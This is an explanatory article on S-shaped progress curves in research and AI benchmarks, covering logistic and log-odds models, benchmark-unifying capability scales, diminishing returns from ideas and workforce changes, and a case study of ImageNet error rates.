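# S-shaped progress curves in research directions and AI benchmarks

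## What an S-shaped progress curve is and why position on it matters

An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then flattens towards a ceiling. Researchers fit such curves to the spread of epidemics, the growth of animal populations and the adoption of new technologies. In artificial intelligence (AI), people often describe progress on a benchmark in the same way. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. People also describe progress in research directions this way, where a direction is a line of work that pursues one goal with one family of methods. A direction's current position on its curve matters to anyone deciding where to put next year's money and staff.

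Suppose a laboratory can fund one of two research directions for another year. Each direction has its own benchmark, scored from 0 to 100, and a point is worth the same on both benchmarks. The two directions have cost the same so far. The scores below are invented.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (today) | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 3 | 7 | 15 | 25 | 33 | 37 | 39 |
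| Direction B | 3 | 6 | 11 | 20 | 33 | 50 | 67 |

Both directions have gained 30 points in four years, an average return of 7.5 points a year. The marginal return, which is the gain from the next unit of effort, is 4 points for A and 17 for B. The laboratory can't recover what it has already spent, so it should choose by marginal return. The average is misleading because it lags behind changes in the yearly gain. A's yearly gains were 4, 8, 10 and 8 points, so its average rose from 4 to 6, then to 7.3 and 7.5. The average is now at its highest, although the yearly gain has begun to fall and is about to halve.

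For a commitment of several years, the sum of the gains still to come is a better guide than the next year's gain, and it depends even more heavily on the ceiling. A gained more than B in each of the first three years, so a laboratory that looked only one year ahead would have preferred A each time, although B was much further below its ceiling. Someone with only the first five columns could at least notice that A's gains are shrinking. Real cases can be harder, since two curves may agree at every point so far and still level off at different heights, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show in *Sigmoids behaving badly*.

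A learned judge is a model trained on past outcomes to predict which research ideas or directions will succeed. It would help this laboratory only if it could distinguish A from B instead of rating both highly for the same 30 points.

### The logistic curve

Both rows of the table follow the logistic curve, the best-known sigmoid, with scores rounded to whole points. Sandberg and colleagues define it by a differential equation:

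y' = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y is the level reached so far and y' is how fast it is rising. The growth rate k sets how fast the curve climbs at the start, and L is the ceiling. The bracket is the fraction of L still to be gained. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation reduces to y' ≈ ky. This is exponential growth, in which the level rises faster the higher it gets. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and the curve levels off.

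Direction A has a growth rate of 1 a year and a ceiling of 40. Direction B has a growth rate of about 0.69 and a ceiling of 100. At today's score of 33, the equation gives A a speed of 1 × (1 − 33/40) × 33, or about 5.8 points a year, and B a speed of 0.69 × (1 − 33/100) × 33, or about 15.3. A is the worse investment despite its higher growth rate, because its score is already more than four-fifths of its ceiling.

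The inflection point is where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. The right-hand side of the equation multiplies out to give y' = ky − (k/L)y². Plotted against y, this is a symmetrical arch that is zero at y = 0 and y = L, so it peaks halfway between them, at y = L/2. The growth rate there is kL/4, or 10 points a year for A and about 17 for B, which matches the largest yearly gains in the table. A passed its inflection point at a score of 20, between years 2 and 3, and B reaches its own at 50, a year from now.

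A sigmoid's inflection point can be somewhere other than half its height. The Gompertz curve, which Sandberg and colleagues list among the common alternatives, has its inflection point at about 37% of the ceiling. They also replace the bracket with a general damping term, which can be any function that falls from 1 to 0 as the level approaches the ceiling, and they obtain an S-shape whenever the resulting speed has a single peak. The logistic curve is therefore one convenient assumption about how growth slows, and a real research direction may slow in some other way.

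Its convenience is clearest on the log-odds scale. The solution of the equation is y = L/(1 + αe^(−kt)), where t is time and α fixes the starting level. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives:

ln(y/(L − y)) = kt − ln α

When the ceiling is 100%, the left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. The right-hand side is a straight line with slope k, so the odds grow by the same factor each year. Direction B's odds of success were 1 to 32 in year 0, then 1 to 16, 1 to 8, 1 to 4 and 1 to 2, and they keep doubling every year afterwards, with no change at the inflection point.

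The log-odds scale stretches the two ends of the range. Doubling the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 raises the score from 50 to 67, but doubling them from 32:1 to 64:1 raises it only from 97 to 98.5. A benchmark score can therefore flatten near the top while the underlying odds improve as fast as before. Direction A's line is straight on this scale only if the analyst uses its true ceiling of 40. With an assumed ceiling of 100, its odds multiply by 2.4 in the first year, by 1.5 in the fourth and by 1.1 in the sixth, so the line bends. A bend on this scale suggests that the ceiling is lower than assumed, or that growth has slowed for some other reason, such as a cut in funding.

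### What the axes measure

The same history can look like an S on one chart and a straight line on another, which causes much of the disagreement about whether progress is slowing. The vertical axis may show a bounded score, an error rate or a measure with no upper bound. A bounded score has to flatten eventually because nobody can score more than 100%. The error rate is 100% minus the score, but people tend to judge it by ratios. If a system's error halves every year, from 32% to 16%, 8%, 4% and 2%, it falls in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The score meanwhile rises from 68% to 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%, and these shrinking gains of 16, 8, 4 and 2 points make the research direction look nearly exhausted. The last halving is proportionally as valuable as the first to a user who has to find and repair every failure, but worth very little to one who only counts correct answers.

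An unbounded measure has no maximum value. Examples are the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete and the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles about every two years according to the version of Moore's law in Murray's (2008) *Technology Dynamics*, a lecture at the MIT Sloan School of Management. If such a measure flattens, the cause must be the method, the effort or a shortage of harder test tasks, rather than the scale.

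The horizontal axis may show calendar time, research effort or compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training an AI system. Murray reproduces an example from Clayton Christensen's 1992 study of computer disk drives, which charted the density of data on every model that any manufacturer introduced between 1970 and 1989. Density improved at a steady average of 34% a year, or roughly 260-fold over the period, so the chart against time showed no S-shape. The same improvement showed increasing returns when plotted against engineering effort. Only this second chart bears directly on how much improvement another unit of engineering effort would bring.

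In other cases, measuring progress against time and against effort leads to the same conclusion. Phthalic anhydride is an industrial chemical used in paint thickeners and softer plastics. Murray reports that scientists at several companies spent some 100 man-years between 1940 and 1958 on better ways of making it from naphthalene, and performance improved steadily. From 1958 to 1972 they spent another 70 man-years but achieved little, and progress eventually stopped. Effort fell only slightly, from about 5.6 man-years per calendar year in the first period to 5 in the second, so a loss of interest can't explain much of the slowdown.

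Compute is a further complication because it can grow very unevenly. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points to a benchmark score. If developers raise compute tenfold each year, the score rises by 5 points a year. If they can then only afford to double it each year, the yearly gain drops to about 1.5 points. The score bends sharply when plotted against time but stays on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The slowdown comes from the budget, since each tenfold increase in compute still adds 5 points.

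Returns can also diminish without an S-shape. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, describes studies of aircraft assembly in which the fourth plane needed 80% as much direct labour as the second, the eighth 80% as much as the fourth, and so on with each doubling. If the second plane takes 100 hours, the fourth takes 80, the sixteenth about 51 and the thirty-second about 41. On ordinary axes the curve drops quickly and then flattens, like the upper half of an S turned upside down. With logarithmic scales on both axes it is a straight line. This is a power law, a relation in which each tenfold increase in input multiplies the remaining quantity by the same factor, here about 0.48. It has no inflection point, and each further saving takes more planes than the last.

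Even with sensible axes, the figures may mislead. In the mid-2000s the pharmaceutical industry appeared to have reached the flat part of a curve, because regulators had approved fewer new drugs after 1996 while research costs kept climbing. Murray gives several reasons to distrust that picture. Regulators had been clearing a backlog around the start of the series, so the later fall may have been a return to trend. Inflation in biomedical research costs accounted for a significant part of the growth in spending. Approval counts also missed valuable uses discovered only after a drug was on sale. Murray thought the industry was moving from a chemistry-based curve to a biology-based one, based on a growing number of compounds in early development, which is weaker evidence than approved drugs would have been.

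### Foster's physical limits, and whose ceiling it is

The idea of applying the S-curve to research effort owes much to the management consultant Richard Foster, whose *Innovation* (1986) describes technologies approaching a physical limit. Murray summarises the pattern as research productivity that first increases and then declines within a given physical "architecture", meaning a basic design. Early work goes slowly because researchers are still experimenting, failing often and assembling the right skills. Progress speeds up once they settle on a design and can divide the work into narrower problems. Eventually they reach the limits of the design. For example, a sailing ship is limited by the power of the wind, and copper wire can carry only so much traffic.

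Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, starts the cycle later, at a major breakthrough, and ends it at the next major barrier. The marginal productivity of research is high at first and declines more or less continuously as researchers exhaust the new territory. The slow part of the S then falls largely before the cycle begins, in the years or even decades that a few inventors spend on a first working prototype. Small gains in a young direction may therefore mean that a breakthrough is still ahead, but Ayres also notes that most efforts to build a first prototype included false starts.

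There is some disagreement about how far investors can rely on the shape. Schilling and Esmundo (2009), in *Technology S-curves in renewable energy alternatives*, say that plotting performance against money or effort most often produces an S, and that the curves offer insight into the relative payoff of competing technologies. Murray is more cautious, telling students that the S-curve is "not a magic forecasting tool" but a way of prompting questions such as which measure to plot. Two decades of disk-drive data support this caution, because they showed no flattening from which to extrapolate.

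Foster's limit applies to a method and can differ from a benchmark's ceiling, the highest score the test allows. That ceiling is 100%, or somewhat less where the answer key contains mistakes, as it does on the image-recognition test ImageNet. A research direction may stall well below the ceiling, as direction A does at 40. This is stagnation, and it can end when researchers bring in a new method. In saturation, the top systems are already so close to the ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them, so researchers need a harder test instead of a new method.

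A field contains many research directions and usually many benchmarks, so it can keep progressing after any one of them has flattened. Chemists who had exhausted the gains from naphthalene could turn to orthoxylene, a raw material that yields up to 1.4 pounds of phthalic anhydride per pound, where naphthalene yields 1.2. But orthoxylene cost too much until the early 1960s, when advances in oil refining increased the supply. For disk drives, Murray draws separate curves for changes in a component, such as the move from ferrite to thin-film recording heads, and for changes in the architecture, such as the move from 14-inch to 8-inch and then 5.25-inch disks. Christensen's industry-wide series combined drives of every design, so its steady rate of 34% a year could hold even while individual components or designs were close to their limits.

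## Models that explain why progress would slow, or only seem to

A curve may flatten because of the scoring rule, because few good ideas are left to find, or because researchers are leaving the field. In the last case, hiring may restore much of the old pace. A simple model of each cause shows what curve to expect.

### Steady ability on a bounded scale

Suppose a system's chance of solving a task depends only on the gap between the system's ability and the task's difficulty:

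chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

This is the simplest form of item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. A system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e (about 2.7), so the log-odds rise by one. The table below shows a field whose best system starts with an ability of zero and gains one unit a year. Every task on its benchmark has a difficulty of 3.

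| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Score (%) | 5 | 12 | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 |

Ability grows by the same amount every year, but the score rises by 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points. The inflection point at 50% is where ability overtakes the difficulty of the tasks.

A bounded scale can even hide a speed-up. If ability rose by two units a year after year 4, the score would go from 73% to 95% and then to 99%. The last gain would be only 4 points, even though ability was rising twice as fast as before. But steadily rising ability can't produce a plateau in the middle of the scale. If a score stays at 73% year after year, either ability has stopped rising, or the remaining tasks are faulty or need something the field's methods don't supply.

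### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply this idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. The team, from the research organisation Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, uses the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic function, C_m is the capability of AI system m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep and a small gain in capability takes a system from failing most of them to solving most of them. A wide mix of easy and hard tasks gives a gentler slope.

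In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) have the same estimated difficulty but different slopes. On Epoch's current scale, a system needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML. If capability rose by 14 points a year, going from 20% to 80% would take about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI might conclude that a research direction had advanced quickly and then stalled within a year.

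Two benchmarks can be placed on the same scale if some systems have been tested on both. Suppose system X scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, and both have a slope of 1. Its log-odds are about 2 on the old benchmark and −1 on the new one, so the new one is 3 units harder. System Y has been tested only on the new benchmark and scored 73%, which puts it 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty and 4 units above the old one's. Y is therefore 2 units more capable than X. It would score about 98% on the old benchmark, only 10 points above X, compared with a 46-point lead on the new one.

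Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs. They left out systems with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, then chose the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the observed scores. Since only differences in capability affect the scores, the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. The team set both by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

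The formula doesn't include dates or compute, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time. The capability of the best systems at release still rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about 0.55 units. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times with random groups of benchmarks removed, the median rate was 0.54 units a year. Many individual benchmarks saturated within a few years or even months, as expected when capability rises steadily but scores have a maximum.

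The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a continuously updated version of this scale. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the index has no maximum. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. In Epoch AI's analysis of data from 1 September 2026, the best of these models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models. The record rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It rose at nearly 15 points a year in both intervals, with no sign of flattening.

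### How far to trust the straight line

A single number can't describe everything a system can do. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Still, for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Anthropic's version differs from Epoch's. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a system carries out many steps by itself, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's.

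The logistic curve is also an assumption. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted just as well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic). The data therefore support limits at both ends, but don't confirm that scores follow a smooth S-curve. Most systems still score near zero on the newest and hardest benchmarks. The team suspects that it has overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks, because scores on the flat part of the curve give little information about how far away the steep part is.

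A deeper disagreement is whether equal steps on the index represent equal progress. Epoch AI holds that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) replies in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the size of a step depends on the assumed curve. On every benchmark, after allowing for slope, the logistic formula treats a rise from 27% to 50% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. If benchmarks follow curves of different shapes, the scores can show which systems are more capable, but not by how much.

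This matters because the benchmarks change along with the systems. If real progress slowed while new benchmarks separated similar systems more and more sharply, the index could still rise in a straight line. The fit estimates each benchmark's slope, but it can distinguish a steeper benchmark from a bigger improvement only by assuming that all benchmarks share one basic shape. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, at which reasoning models are particularly good. Lewis suggests that this change could partly explain the apparent speed-up in 2024, but describes the evidence as far from conclusive.

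The speed-up appears on some other measures but not all. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to four measures of progress and compared how well each predicted later results. It found a speed-up in the ECI, in an index of mathematics benchmarks and in the logarithm of the time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes half the time), but none in WeirdML. Epoch points out that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't targeted, and that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Lewis notes that WeirdML is a single benchmark with a gentle slope, so a change in the mix of tests can't affect it. Both explanations fit, and one short series is too little data to tell which is right.

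Six of Epoch's eight curves could only show steady or accelerating progress, so the comparison was better suited to finding an acceleration than a slowdown. The other two, made of joined straight lines, could also have shown a slowdown. On the three measures that sped up, the best fit was a pair of lines with the second steeper than the first. The index is good evidence that new systems keep overtaking old ones long after individual benchmarks have saturated, but weaker evidence that the improvements are staying the same size.

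### Drawing ideas from a thinning pool

Progress can also slow on a scale with no upper bound, because the best idea so far gets harder to beat. If each research idea is a random draw from the same distribution of quality, and only the best so far counts, the nth idea sets a record with probability 1/n, because each of the n ideas is equally likely to be the best. The tenth idea has a 10% chance of beating all earlier ones and the thousandth has a 0.1% chance, even though both are equally good on average.

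The size of the improvements depends on the distribution. In an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, high quality becomes rarer by the same factor with each extra unit. An idea that beats the record therefore beats it by 1 unit on average, however high the record already stands. The expected best is then equal to the expected number of records:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

This comes to about 2.9 after 10 draws, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of ideas adds about 2.3 units. The table compares these values with those for two other distributions that have the same mean.

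| Expected best after | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality spread evenly from 0 to 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Exponential | 1.0 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1.0 | 2.8 | 8.9 | 28.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, doubling the level cuts the number of ideas that reach it to a quarter. The expected best keeps rising with more draws, and each record beats the last by more on average. Yet the average gain from an extra draw falls, from about 0.07 units between the 10th and 100th draws to 0.02 between the 100th and 1,000th. This gain falls for any distribution, because a new idea helps only if it beats the best so far, which can only rise.

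Long gaps between records are normal under this model. After 100 draws, there is an even chance that the next 100 will bring no record, because the best of the 200 is equally likely to fall in either half. The same is true of 1,000 draws and the next 1,000. If a laboratory tests ideas at a constant rate, a flat stretch as long as the project's whole history would therefore not be surprising, and it wouldn't show that the method has reached its limit. The sizes of successive records are better evidence about a limit, since they shrink when quality has an upper bound but stay the same on average in the exponential case.

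Progress slows in a similar way when ideas come from a finite pool and their gains add up, instead of only the best idea counting. Suppose a method allows 100 equally valuable improvements and each attempt finds one at random, which may already have been found. On average, researchers will have found about 63 after 100 attempts, 87 after 200 and 95 after 300. The expected gain from each attempt is proportional to the number of improvements not yet found.

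Neither version produces the slow start of an S, because in both the first attempts bring the largest gains. In the logistic equation, y' = k(1 − y/L)y, the shrinking pool explains the factor (1 − y/L) but not the final factor y, through which past progress speeds up further progress. That effect could come from earlier results that make later ideas easier to find or test, such as the skills and settled designs in Foster's account. A pool that shrinks from the outset fits Ayres's account better, because there the slow years come before the breakthrough.

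The assumption that draws are independent and identically distributed is strong. Researchers usually try the most promising ideas first, so if their judgement is at all reliable, returns fall faster than the model predicts. They also learn from failures, which raises the quality of later draws. A new method may let researchers draw from a different distribution, in which case the 1/n rule would badly underestimate the chance of a record.

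### Researchers who arrive and leave

A growing workforce can produce the slow start of an S-curve even when each researcher-year adds less progress than the one before. In the invented example below, the level reached is ten times the square root of the total researcher-years spent so far. The number of researchers grows for five years and then shrinks.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
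|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1 | 3 | 12 | 33 | 51 | 44 | 25 | 13 |
| Researcher-years so far | 1 | 4 | 16 | 49 | 100 | 144 | 169 | 182 |
| Level reached | 10 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 120 | 130 | 135 |
| Gain per researcher | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The level follows an S-curve over time, with yearly gains of 10, 10, 20, 30, 30, 20, 10 and 5, but the gain per researcher fell every year. When the level was rising fastest, the average researcher contributed less than a tenth as much as the single researcher had in the first year.

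Most of the late flattening comes from researchers leaving. If all 51 had stayed after year 5, the gains in the next three years would have been about 23, 19 and 17, and the level would have reached 159 instead of 135. In year 8 an extra researcher would still have added about 0.4 points, roughly two-thirds as much as at the height of the boom, but a laboratory that looked only at the yearly gains might conclude that the direction was finished.

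A growing workforce bends the curve upwards only if it grows fast enough to outweigh the fall in returns. In the record-draw model with exponential quality, if the number of ideas tested doubles every year (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), the yearly gain settles at about 0.7 and progress follows a nearly straight line. If the number then levels off at 32 a year, the gain drops to 0.4 in the following year and 0.3 in the year after that, even though nobody has left and the ideas are as good as before.

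AI research has similarly relied on rapidly growing inputs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Investment in hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year, while hardware performance per dollar improved about 1.5-fold a year.

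Ho and colleagues estimated how much training compute raises capability on their scale by comparing systems within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in each family used the same data and algorithms but differed in size. A tenfold increase in training compute added about 0.39 units of capability on average, so a fourfold increase would add about 0.23. They attribute roughly another 0.3 units a year to better algorithms. Together, these come close to the observed 0.55 units a year, partly because the team calculated the contribution of algorithms as what remained after subtracting that of compute.

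These estimates imply that the yearly gain would fall from about 0.55 to 0.3 units if compute stopped growing, though the estimated contribution of algorithms ranges widely, from 0.1 to 0.5. The ECI can therefore rise steadily even when returns to compute diminish steeply. Scaling experiments describe these diminishing returns more precisely, often as a power law.

Progress could also increase effort. If AI systems took over more of AI research, each improvement would add to the effort behind the next one, much as the factor y does in the logistic equation. Genewein and colleagues discuss whether this could lead to hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. They expect obstacles to slow such growth into an S-curve well before it became infinite, as usually happens in finite natural systems, but they say nobody knows at what point those obstacles would take effect.

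### Observations that would separate the causes

The best way to check whether the scoring scale makes progress appear to slow is to use a harder test. If the newest systems barely improve on the old benchmark but keep improving on the harder one, the old scale was hiding their progress. If ideas were running out or the workforce were shrinking, improvement would slow on both tests. The harder test must measure the same skill, because gains on new kinds of task could come from a different research direction.

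A falling return at constant effort, on a measure with no upper bound, would suggest a thinning pool of ideas. The record-draw model makes a more exact prediction, that the chance of a record should fall in inverse proportion to the number of ideas tried. Testing this requires a count of the failures too, because a record series lists only the successes. Phthalic anhydride fits the pattern of falling returns, since progress dried up while yearly research effort stayed nearly the same.

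When the number of researchers has changed, it helps to treat each year's gain as the number of researchers times the gain per researcher. Between years 5 and 8 of the invented example, the number of researchers fell to about 25% of its peak and the gain per researcher fell to about 64% of its earlier value. Together these account for the fall in the yearly gain from 30 points to 5, and the loss of researchers accounts for more of it. The level has no inflection point when plotted against total effort. If the departures caused the slowdown, bringing researchers back should restore most of the lost pace.

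The order of events also matters, because people may leave a direction after noticing that it has stopped producing results. If the gain per researcher fell before people left, that would suggest a shortage of ideas. A funding cut or a more fashionable topic is a more likely reason if they left while that gain was holding steady.

A learned judge given only dates and scores could not distinguish between two explanations that call for opposite hiring decisions. Yearly gains rise and later fall when ability improves steadily on a bounded test, and also when the workforce grows and then shrinks. To recommend a hiring decision, the judge would also need results on a second, harder test and a record of the effort spent.

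## ImageNet: how the error rate fell and what set the floor

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that crowdworkers have labelled with the names of objects. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a yearly image-recognition contest on part of the collection, and the winning error rate fell from 28.2% to 2.3%. The organisers published every round's results, and other researchers later rechecked the images and labels. The series is therefore useful for studying how much of a progress curve's flattening comes from the scoring scale, how much from faulty labels and how much from the research itself.

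### The contest and its winners

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the first five years. Entrants received about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, from "red fox" to "water bottle". They then submitted answers for 100,000 test images (150,000 in 2010). Each image had one label, even if it showed several objects. If a photograph with the label "strawberry" also contained an apple, an entrant couldn't know which to name, so the organisers allowed five guesses per image:

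top-5 error = (1/N) Σ_i min_j d_ij

Here N is the number of test images, and d_ij is 0 if guess j for image i matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. An image counts as an error only if all five guesses are wrong. The stricter top-1 error uses only the first guess.

| Year | Winning top-5 error (%) | Points gained | Share of remaining error removed (%) | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 | | | |
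| 2011 | 25.8 | 2.4 | 9 | 0.12 |
| 2012 | 16.4 | 9.4 | 36 | 0.57 |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 4.7 | 29 | 0.39 |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 43 | 0.61 |
| 2015 | 3.57 | 3.1 | 47 | 0.66 |
| 2016 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 16 | 0.18 |
| 2017 | 2.25 | 0.7 | 25 | 0.30 |

The error rates up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and are for entries that used only the official training images. *ILSVRC2017 overview* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the organisers' slides for the last contest, gives rounded figures for all eight years that agree with these. The more exact 2015 figure comes from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and ImageNet's results page lists the 2017 winner's error as 2.251%.

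The 2010 and 2011 winners, from NEC and Xerox, described each image with hand-designed features, such as the directions of edges in small patches, and trained a conventional classifier on them. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep convolutional network, now known as AlexNet. A convolutional network learns its own features by passing small filters over the image, layer after layer. AlexNet had 60 million parameters. The team trained it on graphics processors and used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them.

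Every later winner built on this approach. Clarifai averaged several large networks in 2013. Google's GoogLeNet (2014) was deeper and wider, with extra layers that compressed the data to reduce the computation needed. Microsoft's ResNet (2015) added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, which made it possible to train much deeper networks. The 2017 winner, from the company Momenta and the University of Oxford, used "squeeze-and-excitation", in which the network learns how much weight to give each of its features.

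The older research direction seems to have stalled just as the new one arrived. The best entry with hand-designed features had an error of 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012, when it came second to AlexNet by almost ten points. The record error rate kept falling because AlexNet's method took over from the older one. These yearly results are not fully comparable, since the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 classes in 2011 and replaced another 90 with dog breeds in 2012, which may have made the test harder. They kept the same classes after 2012, so later improvements are easier to compare.

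### One series on three scales

The error rate fell most, in percentage points, with AlexNet, and by 2016 it had almost stopped falling. It fell by an average of 5.6 points a year from 2011 to 2015 and 0.7 points a year from 2015 to 2017.

Progress peaks at a different point when measured by the share of remaining errors each winner removed. ResNet removed 47% of the errors GoogLeNet had left, the largest share in the series, although its drop in percentage points was the smallest since 2011. The next two winners removed 16% and 25% of the errors left by their predecessors.

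On the log-odds scale, where steadily rising ability gives a straight line, accuracy rose by an average of 0.56 a year from 2011 to 2015 and 0.24 a year from 2015 to 2017. The yearly gains in percentage points shrank between 2012 and 2015 because the percentage scale is bounded; the log-odds were rising as fast at the end of that period as at the beginning. Progress slowed after 2015 on both scales, but by a little under 60% in log-odds compared with almost 90% in percentage points.

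Chance can't explain that slowdown, because with 100,000 test images the 95% margin of error on a result of 2.25% is only about 0.1 points. The first step is also still slow in log-odds, so the series is roughly S-shaped even on that scale. However, the slow start is a single step between two different lists of classes, and the slow finish is only two steps.

Faulty labels could explain some of the late slowdown. If no entry could match some of the labels, the true ceiling on accuracy would be below 100%, and the log-odds would need to be recalculated with that ceiling. With a ceiling of about 98.2%, the log-odds would rise by the same average amount before and after 2015, roughly 0.72 a year.

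Later systems have passed that level, at least on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a top-5 accuracy of 98.53% on them for PE-G, a large image-recognition network. If the ceiling were exactly 98.53%, the lowest value this result allows, the average step would still have fallen from 0.68 to 0.50. Unmatchable labels could then explain more than half of the slowdown in log-odds, but not all of it. This calculation is rough because the validation labels are public and the contest used a separate test set.

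### Top-1 accuracy after the contest

The organisers ended the classification contest after 2017, but researchers kept comparing systems by top-1 accuracy on the validation images. AlexNet scored 56.4% on this measure, the best system of 2018 scored 82.9%, and Google's Noisy Student reached 88.4% in late 2019. In log-odds, the first gain is 1.32 over six years, or about 0.22 a year, and the second is 0.45 over roughly two years, so progress did not slow. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) uses ImageNet as its example of continuous growth.

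Noisy Student, however, also learned from a huge number of unlabelled images, whereas the contest had held the training data nearly constant. With only the standard 1.2 million training images, convolutional networks went from 56.4% with AlexNet in 2012 to 78.2% with ResNet-152 in 2015 and 82.9% with PNASNet in 2018. The log-odds rose by about 0.34 a year from 2012 to 2015 and 0.10 a year from 2015 to 2018. *MAPS* (2026) lists ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network from 2022, at 84.1% with the same training data. Larger versions and some other designs score higher, so 84.1% isn't a ceiling.

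Convolutional networks trained on this dataset therefore improved quickly at first and more slowly after 2015. This resembles the upper part of an S-curve, but these scores don't show where it would level off. The slow start is missing because it came before the benchmark, when researchers had already been working on such networks since the 1980s. This fits Ayres's idea that the slow years precede the breakthrough. The pace also depended on the training data, and the slowdown didn't mark the limit of convolutional networks. BiT-L, another such network, scored several points higher, at 87.6% accuracy, after its developers trained it on a much larger set of labelled images.

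It is harder to tell whether transformers, which let a network weigh every part of an image against every other part, follow an S-curve. They became serious competitors in image recognition around 2020, when the ImageNet record was already above 88%, which left little room for a steep rise. The latest results are only slightly higher. *Xray-Visual Models* reports 89.3%, against 89.22% for PE-G, a transformer. Both figures come from linear probing, in which researchers freeze the network and train only a simple classifier on its output. Retraining the whole network usually gives a better score, so 89.3% is a record for linear probing and may understate what the best systems can do. Testing transformers for an S-curve would require a benchmark on which they started with low scores.

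### Human error and the first estimate of label noise

Russakovsky and colleagues made the first attempt to put the falling error rates in perspective by comparing them with human performance. They built an interface that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 classes, and a human annotator chose up to five. The better of two annotators had a top-5 error of 5.1% on 1,500 images, and the other 12.0%. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a paper from Microsoft, reported 4.94%. The researchers believed this was the first published result below the human figure, but added that it didn't mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

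The difference was too small to mean much, even on this dataset. The human error rate of 5.1% came from one well-practised person labelling a sample of 1,500 images, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.1 points either way. More training could also reduce most of the human errors, because annotators mostly confused similar classes, such as some of the 120 dog breeds, or forgot that the right class was on the list. Human performance did not set a floor for machines, since the 2017 winner's error rate was less than half the human rate.

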